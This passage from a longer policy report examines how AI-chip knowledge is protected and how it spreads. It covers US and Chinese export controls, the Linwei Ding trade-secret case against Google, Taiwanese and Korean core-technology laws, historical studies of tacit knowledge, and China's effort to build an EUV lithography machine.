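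The licence requirement applies worldwide, but officials presume approval for close allies and denial for China. For deemed exports, the rules in the eCFR exempt most foreign engineers, but not those whose most recent citizenship or permanent residence is in one of two country groups, which include China and Russia. A Chinese engineer in California therefore needs a licence to study a gate-all-around process, while a German colleague does not.

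BIS softened the strict rule for existing staff through a general licence, which authorises a whole class of exports without individual applications. The licence covers Chinese and other affected staff who worked for the company by 6 September 2024, as long as the employer sends BIS regular reports. The strict rule therefore applies mainly to new hires, so it does nothing about what existing staff know and will take years to change who knows the technology.

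The contrast is hard to justify by importance to AI alone. A rival may learn more about training hardware from a design document for a complete accelerator than from a recipe for one transistor layer, but the recipe is more tightly controlled. A better explanation may be that the recipe is easier to control. Only a few manufacturers hold gate-all-around know-how, and the technology was new enough in 2024 for BIS to act before thousands of people had learned it. As accelerators move to these transistors, more of their technical documents could fall under 3E905, which would narrow the gap in paragraph (a)(6)(iv) without any change to its wording.

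### Layout files that leave China

American law also claims authority over some designs that no American has touched. Paragraph (a)(6)(ii) deals with a Chinese company that designs its own accelerator and wants a foreign foundry to make it. The claim works in three steps:

- The company draws the chip with design software that is subject to American export law, such as a Synopsys or Cadence program.
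- The finished layout file then counts as the direct product of that software, so it becomes subject to American law itself.
- Sending the file out of China requires an American licence if the file is technology for producing a controlled accelerator and the company that developed it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China.

Because so few vendors supply design software, almost any advanced Chinese design could meet these conditions. A company could avoid them by using only Chinese software, but it would have to give up the tools that foundries outside China expect customers to use.

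However, the paragraph has a large exception for files sent to countries in two groups of American partners, which include South Korea and Taiwan. A Chinese designer could therefore send a layout to Samsung or TSMC without needing a licence under this paragraph. Summaries tend to omit this exception. For example, Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules* (2023) describes a licence requirement for sending such technology abroad but doesn't mention the exception. The paragraph also doesn't cover files that stay in China, such as one that Huawei sends to SMIC, though both companies are on the Entity List and face other restrictions.

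In practice BIS controls this route at the foundry instead. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. As National Law Review explains, the November rule removed two ways to rebut that presumption for designers that are in China or have a Chinese parent, among others. Unless BIS has approved or authorised such a designer, the foundry now generally needs a licence to ship the fastest chips to any destination. A Chinese company therefore gains little from being free to send TSMC its layout if TSMC can't ship it the finished chips.

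Controls on chip designs are probably more effective at the foundry than at the border. Customs officers can't see a layout file in an encrypted message, whereas a foundry has to read the file, make masks from it and deliver thousands of chips.

### American engineers in Chinese factories

The limits on "US persons" are the closest thing in export law to a control on tacit knowledge, because they apply to people and their skills, while most of these rules apply to documents. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, an American company, or anyone in the United States.

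Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at factories in China, for example by delivering or servicing equipment. According to Mondaq, this applies even when no product subject to American export law is involved, so an American citizen can break the rule by repairing a Japanese etching machine in such a factory without a licence. Within days of the rule's announcement, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

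The definition of an advanced chip determines which factories the controls cover. Holland & Knight (2024) lists the thresholds as BIS revised them in December 2024. The definition includes logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with any non-planar transistor design, and flash memory with 128 or more layers. BIS also set new limits for DRAM, and therefore for high-bandwidth memory, based on the size and density of the memory cells.

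BIS narrowed the rule in 2023 for Americans who work for companies from the United States and allied countries. The rule still makes taking a job at SMIC risky for an American process engineer. But it does not apply to a Taiwanese, Korean or Japanese engineer with the same skills who has never lived in America, or to an American who gives up citizenship and leaves. Limits on these people depend on their own governments and former employers.

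### Design software as a bargaining chip

The United States can also restrict the tools engineers use to design chips. Since 2022 it has controlled software made specially for laying out gate-all-around chips. In December 2024, according to Holland & Knight, BIS clarified its controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program. Vendors license design software for fixed periods, so a customer that can't get a new key eventually loses access to software already installed on its computers.

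In late May 2025 BIS went much further, telling Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip-design software to customers in China. It did this by private letter, which binds the company that receives it without changing the published rules. In early July BIS withdrew the requirement as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own restrictions on rare-earth exports.

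The restriction on chip-design software was in force for six weeks, which is too short to show what a lasting ban would do. Designing an accelerator takes far longer, and customers could keep using most of the software they already had. The software is a real chokepoint, but the government lifted the restriction when China threatened a supply that America depends on, so neither Chinese designers nor advocates of compute governance can count on the policy staying the same. The episode also gave Chinese companies a reason to try local programs before the next dispute.

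Later that July, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export law. The Justice Department said the company had sold design tools between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology. The US government had added the university to the Entity List in February 2015 because of its work on supercomputers, which the government linked to simulations of nuclear explosions. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold the tools to the university under an alias, the Central South CAD Center, knowing who the customer was. Some of the technology then went to Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the university. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, about 3% of its 2024 revenue.

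The sales were illegal because of who the customer was, regardless of what the software could do. The case shows that a large vendor can be criminally convicted, but also how slowly this happens. The plea came ten years after the first sales and four years after the last, and any chips the university designed in the meantime still exist.

### The exclusion for published work

These technology controls do not require companies to keep anything secret. Part 734 of the regulations excludes published information, which means information that its owner has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution, for instance in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. Patents and published patent applications are also outside the regulations. Google has described several generations of its TPU in research papers, which anyone may send to people in China.

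A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on publication. A Chinese doctoral student in California can therefore work on a new accelerator architecture without a licence. A sponsor may review the paper before publication to check for the sponsor's confidential information or patentable inventions, but the exclusion no longer applies if the sponsor can forbid publication of the results. Confidential design files that a company lends to the laboratory remain subject to export controls even when the research itself is excluded.

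Export law protects hardware knowledge only as long as its owner wants to keep it secret. Nvidia could lawfully publish an unclassified account of how its next chip works, and that account would then no longer need an export licence. Companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish, and the government relies on those reasons.

### China's draft controls

China has also moved to control exports of some of its own hardware knowledge. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists 6 of the 23 as proposed bans and 17 as proposed licence requirements. Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export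 Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal on 3 December.

Much of the draft concerns models and AI agents, but it also covers hardware knowledge. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* reports that exporters would need a licence for the design technology of 2.5-dimensional and 3-dimensional AI chips. CoWoS-type packaging produces 2.5-dimensional chips, while 3-dimensional chips have their parts stacked vertically. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the draft also covers computing clusters, so China would list a form of systems know-how by name. This makes sense for a country with weaker chips, which has to get more out of packaging and networking. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the entries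 on chip design, memory and clusters mainly as protection for intellectual property, and those on hacking tools as a matter of state security.

One part has been in force since 16 October. It requires exporters to register before they transfer ownership of any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of them. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign owners with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review later led the parties to reverse the deal. Under the new catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved its headquarters first.

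China's proposed exceptions resemble the American ones. The commerce ministry told reporters that the AI controls would exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers (reprinted in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). They would also exclude products made with a listed technology, so a company could sell a finished accelerator abroad but would need a licence to share its design.

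China treats layout files in nearly the opposite way to America. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry proposes automatic licences for Chinese companies that have their chips made abroad. The ministry proposes the same for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas. Beijing has good reason to let these files leave the country, because foreign foundries can make better chips than Chinese foundries can. The main obstacle to that trade is the American restriction on the foreign foundries.

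## Trade-secret law and the theft of Google's chip documents

Export law lets a company publish its hardware knowledge, while trade-secret law helps a company that wants to keep that knowledge secret when someone takes it. The main American test of trade-secret law in AI hardware is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. He copied more than a thousand documents, many of them about the company's chips and data centres, while he looked for work and then set up a business in China.

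### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code, nearly any technical or business information, in any form, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Chip layouts, etching recipes and scheduling software can all qualify.

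A trade secret has no expiry date, while a patent lasts about 20 years. But trade-secret law forbids only improper ways of getting the secret, such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of confidentiality. It allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, so a competitor may buy an Nvidia GPU and take it apart layer by layer under a microscope. In the formula for delay, trade-secret law can lengthen the time a competitor needs to obtain the secret by hiring or theft, but not the time it needs to reinvent the technology.

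"Reasonable measures" usually means limiting access and telling employees that the information is confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Courts don't demand perfect security. In a case about Goodyear's tyre-building machines, an appeals court said that a jury could find that a fence, a checkpoint and confidentiality agreements were reasonable measures. It added that a company need not withhold information about its machines from the employees who use them.

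The law is weakest on tacit knowledge. A company can sue a former employee, but under the federal statute a judge can't forbid her to take a new job, and can put conditions on the job only if there is evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, not merely that she knows one. In August 2022 the chairman of a Chinese start-up asked Ding whether he could tell its engineers about Google's internal document library. The Wire China reports from messages shown at the trial that Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was right about his general skill, which he could take anywhere, but a secret he had memorised would still have belonged to Google.

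### Theft and economic espionage

Federal law has two crimes for stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each, one pair for each category of document.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the thief means to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, or its agent or instrumentality, in any way |
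| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Prosecutors need not prove it |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest standard fine for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |

A company can be an instrumentality if a foreign government substantially owns or controls it. Neither crime requires actual damage to the trade secret's owner.

Ding argued before the trial that he couldn't have committed espionage because no government had sponsored the theft and he had disclosed nothing. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments. Section 1831 requires only that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, and the benefit can be strategic or reputational. But the judge already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help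 the Chinese state rather than to take an opportunity it offered him.

### What Ding copied

Ding came to the United States from China in 2010, worked at the chip company Marvell and at Cadence, and joined Google in 2019. He developed software that helped GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centres, and his job also gave him access to internal documents on TPUs. He became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before the thefts began, so the deemed-export rule wouldn't have applied to him even if it had covered accelerators.

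His method was simple. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets among them covered:

- the architecture of Google's TPU chips and systems, and of its GPU systems
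- the software through which the chips communicate and carry out tasks
- the software that runs thousands of chips as one supercomputer
- the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data quickly inside its clusters

The original charges, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), list specifications for versions 4 and 6 of the TPU but no layout files. A foundry couldn't have made a TPU from a specification alone, so the documents were mostly valuable to someone who wanted to design a similar chip or, more realistically, to run a large cluster of chips bought elsewhere.

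Reports of how much he took vary widely because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the first indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the revised indictment, February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything Ding transferred between spring 2022 and spring 2023, by the government's count |
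| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

The Justice Department's "more than two thousand pages" refers to the last of these. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) mentions 14,000 files, which is almost certainly a mistake for pages. The alleged trade secrets made up about 8% of the documents and 17% of the pages. The rest included harmless material, such as a cartoon that Google had marked confidential.

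### A plan to rebuild Google's platform

Ding was at first looking for a better job, and from 2021 to early 2022 a recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies, without much success. According to the recruiter, one company thought Google had built so much of its own infrastructure, and integrated it so closely, that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. This is only one recruiter's message, but it suggests that much systems know-how is specific to the company where people learned it.

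In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and that month he uploaded his first 129 files. Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer in June. By February 2023 the two men planned to buy a large number of accelerators, preferably Nvidia A100s or H100s, and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They would have needed to buy chips rather than manufacture TPUs, and Google's documents could not have helped them overcome the restrictions the United States had placed on sales of both Nvidia models to China the previous autumn.

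One investment firm turned the pair down because their pitch left too many technical points unexplained. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for detail.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for managing clusters. He got it into MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, with an application that prosecutors called fraudulent. They said his product video showed Google's technology and that he had set up a fake email account for a Google vice-president to write his own reference. At the programme's public pitch day in Beijing in November, a slide listed him among fewer than ten people in the world who could build clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators. Five days later, he circulated a company document that said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Zhisuan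 had two full-time employees and one part-time at the time.

### The verdict and the acquittal

At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the 105 documents weren't trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, some carried no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made part of the content public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Ding's lawyers also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors answered that the documents would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years.

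The defence's most interesting point is that 160,000 employees had access to the information. That is hard to reconcile with the indictment, which said that Google restricted the relevant secrets to staff whose work required them. But those employees worked under confidentiality agreements, and a company can't develop software for its own chips if its engineers know nothing about them. The jury took about three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts.

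Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. But on 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage.

The judge's reasoning was based on the time between the uploads and the evidence of Ding's intent. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets by uploading them between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023, when he courted a state-owned company in Shanghai and prepared an application to a government talent programme. At a June hearing, described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, the judge found it very hard to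 infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

The government then pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he was clearly dealing with state bodies. But the judge doubted that moving documents Ding had already stolen could count as a second theft, and said that prosecutors hadn't presented the download to the jury as a theft. In his final ruling, he added that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he concluded that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

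On this reading, a thief who takes secrets first and looks for a state customer later has committed only ordinary theft, unless prosecutors can prove that he stole again after changing his mind. This leaves a gap in controlling where hardware knowledge ends up, because China's government can benefit just as much from documents stolen for private profit. Yet a looser rule would come close to treating any business plan in China as espionage, since so many potential customers there belong to the state. The judge had already worried about this in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

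Economic espionage cases against state-owned companies can also end without a conviction. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

### Twelve months less a day

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. Federal guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, base the sentence for theft largely on the financial loss the thief caused or intended. Ding's lawyers argued for a range of zero to six months, saying that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors couldn't show he intended any loss. They cited the judge's finding that Ding never built a product from the documents (MLex, 2026, *Ex-Google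 engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*).

On 1 September Judge Chhabria went above that range and sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to Mint, he said that zero to six months wouldn't reflect how serious the offence was, and that he also found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow" on grounds of deterrence. He ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

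At sentencing, the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Twelve days earlier, in his order granting partial acquittal, he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Perhaps the copying was systematic but the plan for using the copies was feeble.

The guidelines are poorly suited to this kind of theft. Google still has its documents, so its accounts may show no loss even if a competitor saves years of work. The court also had no reason to estimate how much sooner someone else could have trained a frontier model, which is the harm that matters for the control of frontier AI.

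### Harm and deterrence

Ding had the first files for about 19 months before Google caught him, but he built nothing with them, and Zhisuan is now defunct. A defence expert who reviewed the 105 documents thought it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate Google's system, or even parts of it. He was a paid witness, but the facts are consistent with his view.

Ding's case can't show that stolen design documents are harmless in capable hands, though. He was a mid-level engineer with three employees and no cluster. Huawei has thousands of chip designers who could have compared Google's choices with their own, and it could have profited from just a few good ideas. The FBI also interrupted Ding by searching his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. If agents had come two days later, he could have been in China with the files,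 out of reach of an American court.

Ding's theft shows how hard such thefts are to notice. Google's monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, but Ding pasted the text into Notes, which removed the labels the software looked for. He also had an intern swipe his badge in California while he was in China. The indictment describes an automatic alert for this kind of mismatch between an employee's badge and his network address, but Google missed the mismatch. In early December 2023 an investigator questioned Ding about a separate batch of uploads. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google discovered the main theft three weeks later, when someone outside the company told it about Ding's pitch in Beijing.

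Ding might have got away with the theft if he hadn't advertised his Google experience on stage. Long sentences have little effect on people who don't expect to be caught, so better detection would probably deter more thefts than a few extra years in prison. Ding's lawyers described deportation as a possible consequence of his conviction, but it would be a weak penalty for someone who had already booked a flight out of the country.

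American sentences for stealing technology vary widely. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking secrets from Google's self-driving car project, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. The department announced that Chenguang Gong got 46 months for taking missile-detection technology. These cases don't show how many engineers decided against stealing, or how many stole and were never caught.

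### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea give extra protection to technologies on a government list, which allows the state to decide in advance which knowledge matters most. American prosecutors have to prove, document by document, that information was a trade secret, and to prove espionage they must also connect the theft to a foreign government.

Under South Korea's 2006 Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, the government designates "national core technologies", including some for making memory chips. Even a company that owns a core technology needs approval to export it if it developed the technology with state funding. Other owners have to notify the government, which can intervene. Leaking a core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. Since July 2025 prosecutors have only had to prove that the offender knew the technology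 would be used abroad. Before that, they had to prove that use abroad was the offender's purpose. Korean courts have used such laws against former employees of memory makers.

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to protect trade secrets in "national core key technologies", which include chipmaking processes at 14 nanometres and below. Taking such secrets for a foreign government or an organisation it controls carries 5 to 12 years in prison. Taking them with the intention of using them abroad carries 3 to 10 years, and prosecutors don't have to show that any government was involved. Under a similar rule, prosecutors would only have had to prove that Ding took Google's secrets intending to use them in China, whoever his customers were.

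Taiwan's best-known case under the Act involved Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies chipmaking tools to TSMC. Chen Li-ming worked on yield at TSMC before moving to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Between late 2023 and mid-2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential data about the etching machines in TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and the data was photographed for him. Prosecutors said that Tokyo Electron could use it to improve its etching machines and sell more of them to TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The data doesn't seem to have been meant for a rival foundry.

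TSMC detected irregularities and reported them in July 2025. In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison, three other TSMC engineers to 6, 3 and 2 years, and a Tokyo Electron employee to a suspended term of 10 months. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$5 million), but may suspend the fine if the subsidiary pays TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. This was the first case against a company under the Act's rules on core technologies. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected appeals from Chen and from Chen Wei-chieh, the engineer sentenced to six years, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports.

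Chen will serve about ten times as long as Ding for helping Tokyo Electron, a company from a friendly country, sell machines to TSMC. The longer sentence is partly justified because a toolmaker supplies many foundries, and what it learns from TSMC could improve the machines it sells to TSMC's competitors. Investigators also found other TSMC secrets in the cloud storage of Tokyo Electron's subsidiary. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties, according to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026). Unlike Ding, Chen delivered current process data to people who knew how to use it, so the difference in sentences reflects the conduct as well as the law.

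It is too early to tell whether Taiwan's longer sentences deter anyone. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that ten days before the Supreme Court's decision, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents for China. They came across him while investigating a suspected spy network with links to the Chinese military.

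## How hardware knowledge spreads despite secrecy

Courts can jail an engineer who takes documents, but the rival still has the knowledge it gained from her. Premise 3 of the argument assumes that hardware knowledge stays with its holders. Whether it does depends on how much a rival learns from stolen files, hired engineers, licences and disassembled machines. Most of the careful research on this concerns other technologies, such as lasers, nuclear weapons and fighter aircraft.

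### What copying took in other fields

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins visited laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Although the physicists were competent and the design was public, Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written instructions alone. Every successful team had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one, and talking to someone who only knew the literature didn't help. The builders passed on some knowledge without being aware that they had it. For example, the lead from the capacitor to one electrode had to be short, and teams that copied the layout of an existing laser got this right before anyone realised it mattered.

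MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to the atomic bomb, using historical records and interviews with American weapons designers. They recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

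Missing tacit knowledge explains only part of those four years, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes a case without that problem. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests still failed. One explosion didn't knock down the tower that held the device. But Livermore was trying out new designs and materials, so its failures don't show how hard it would have been to copy an old bomb.

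Dennis expects a determined programme that lacks tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but he doesn't think the lack will stop it. He also points out that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that nearly any state could build a basic gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that enriches uranium, without foreign help or controlled materials. He drew on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviews with technical directors in nearly a dozen countries, as he describes in MIT News' *3 Questions*. By his count, 14 countries succeeded with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The technical barrier was real in the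 1950s but disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Managing a research programme remained difficult, and this seems to have defeated Libya and possibly Iraq.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about advanced weapons, arguing that they have become harder to copy because they have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Onboard software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Each new part can interfere with the others, and engineers learn to find and fix such conflicts mostly by building similar aircraft.

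They test this on two cases. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship despite many obstacles, while China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite many advantages. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) lists those advantages. A Soviet physicist had published the theory behind stealth in 1962, American professors had published technical work since the 1980s, Chinese and Russian experts had examined an American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia, and Chinese spies had sought the rest of the information.

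Two cases are too few to support such a general claim, and these two differ in more than their date. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged technology that several navies already had, while stealth needed new research. It suggests precision-guided weapons as a fairer modern comparison, and China seems to have mastered those more easily. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The Gillis pointed to China's failure to make reliable engines for its newest fighters, but China has since fitted Chinese engines to its J-20 stealth fighter.

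Kemp and the Gillis disagree less than it seems, because they describe different kinds of technology. Kemp's countries only had to match a 1960s centrifuge, which still enriches uranium well enough for a bomb, and their machine tools kept getting better. A fighter jet has to beat the other side's newest fighter. Leading-edge chipmaking is more like the fighter, since rivals keep improving, but an AI developer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them. Old generations of chip technology probably spread as centrifuges did, and the newest ones much more slowly.

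The Gillis argued in The Washington Post that the value of a stolen secret depends on how far the rival has already got, which matters for chips too. Engineers on the F-117, the first stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. A rival that has reached that last stage by itself may gain a great deal from one stolen detail, such as how to produce a certain material, that would be nearly worthless to a beginner.

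### The Chinese EUV prototype

China's attempt to copy ASML's EUV lithography machines is an important current test of whether hiring can defeat secrecy. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype early that year, citing unnamed people who know the project. They said the machine generates EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government and Huawei, which coordinates the work, didn't comment.

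Former ASML engineers led the work. In 2019 China began recruiting chip experts abroad aggressively, offering help with buying a home and signing bonuses that started at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). Recruiters especially sought recently retired engineers born in China, who knew a lot and had few professional ties left to lose. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, then recognised former colleagues in the laboratory who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, who once headed light-source technology at ASML, joined an institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

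ASML could do little to prevent this. European privacy law limits how closely it can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, kept working in Beijing with government support.

The engineers also needed hardware. The project salvages parts from older ASML machines, buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer, and uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. Reuters' sources thought reverse engineering would have been almost impossible without the ASML veterans. The veterans' work would also have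 been much harder without parts to study, so controls on second-hand machines and spare parts protect knowledge as well as equipment.

The optics have been the hardest part to replace. The German company Carl Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, which take months to produce, and the Chinese team has struggled to get anything comparable. The team's prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. By hiring people from ASML, China learned how the whole machine works, but much less of what Zeiss knows about mirrors.

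The Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Judging by ASML's history, 2030 looks ambitious but possible. ASML had a working prototype in 2001. In 2008 AMD and IBM announced a working test chip with one layer printed by an ASML EUV machine, and customers did not sell EUV-made chips in quantity until 2019. At the same pace from 2025, China would have a test chip in 2032 and mass production in 2043. China should be faster because it knows the method works and which approaches failed, though it has to do without ASML's suppliers.

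Experts quoted in The Korea Herald doubt the timetable. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but a machine for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within the next decade. Nikon and Canon dominated lithography for years and never made EUV work. The machines have more than 100,000 components, and the masks, light-sensitive chemicals and protective films have to be developed along with them. However, Ahn was judging a target of mass production by 2028, while Reuters reported a target of working chips on the prototype. The Chinese team could meet that target even if Ahn is right about mass production.

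China is further along with immersion lithography, the older method, which prints through a layer of water. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, had begun producing such machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT are among the expected customers. ASML sells more than 100 immersion machines a year. The Chinese machines still need testing, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that a handful of tools is little evidence that they can print thousands of wafers accurately and without breaking down.

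Even mediocre immersion machines would matter, because SMIC could fall back on them if the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling or servicing its own. Secrecy and export controls seem to have delayed China by many years. ASML sold its first immersion machines in the early 2000s, so China is about two decades behind in immersion lithography. For most of that time, though, Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML and had little reason to wait for a local supplier.

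### Engineers who changed employers

Process know-how has also moved between foundries when engineers changed employers. Liang Mong-song was one of TSMC's leading researchers until 2009 and later went to Samsung. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already making 14-nanometre chips. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, which was still struggling with 28 nanometres. When he offered to resign in 2020, he wrote that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, down to 7 nanometres, in about three years, and that this would normally take ten or more.

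Liang had an interest in praising his own record, and SMIC also had Western machines and a lot of state money. But SMIC later sold 7-nanometre chips made without EUV machines. One experienced leader evidently helps a foundry that already has engineers and equipment. A court order that expires at the end of a year does little to stop such a leader, especially if it comes after he has taught his new colleagues most of what they needed.

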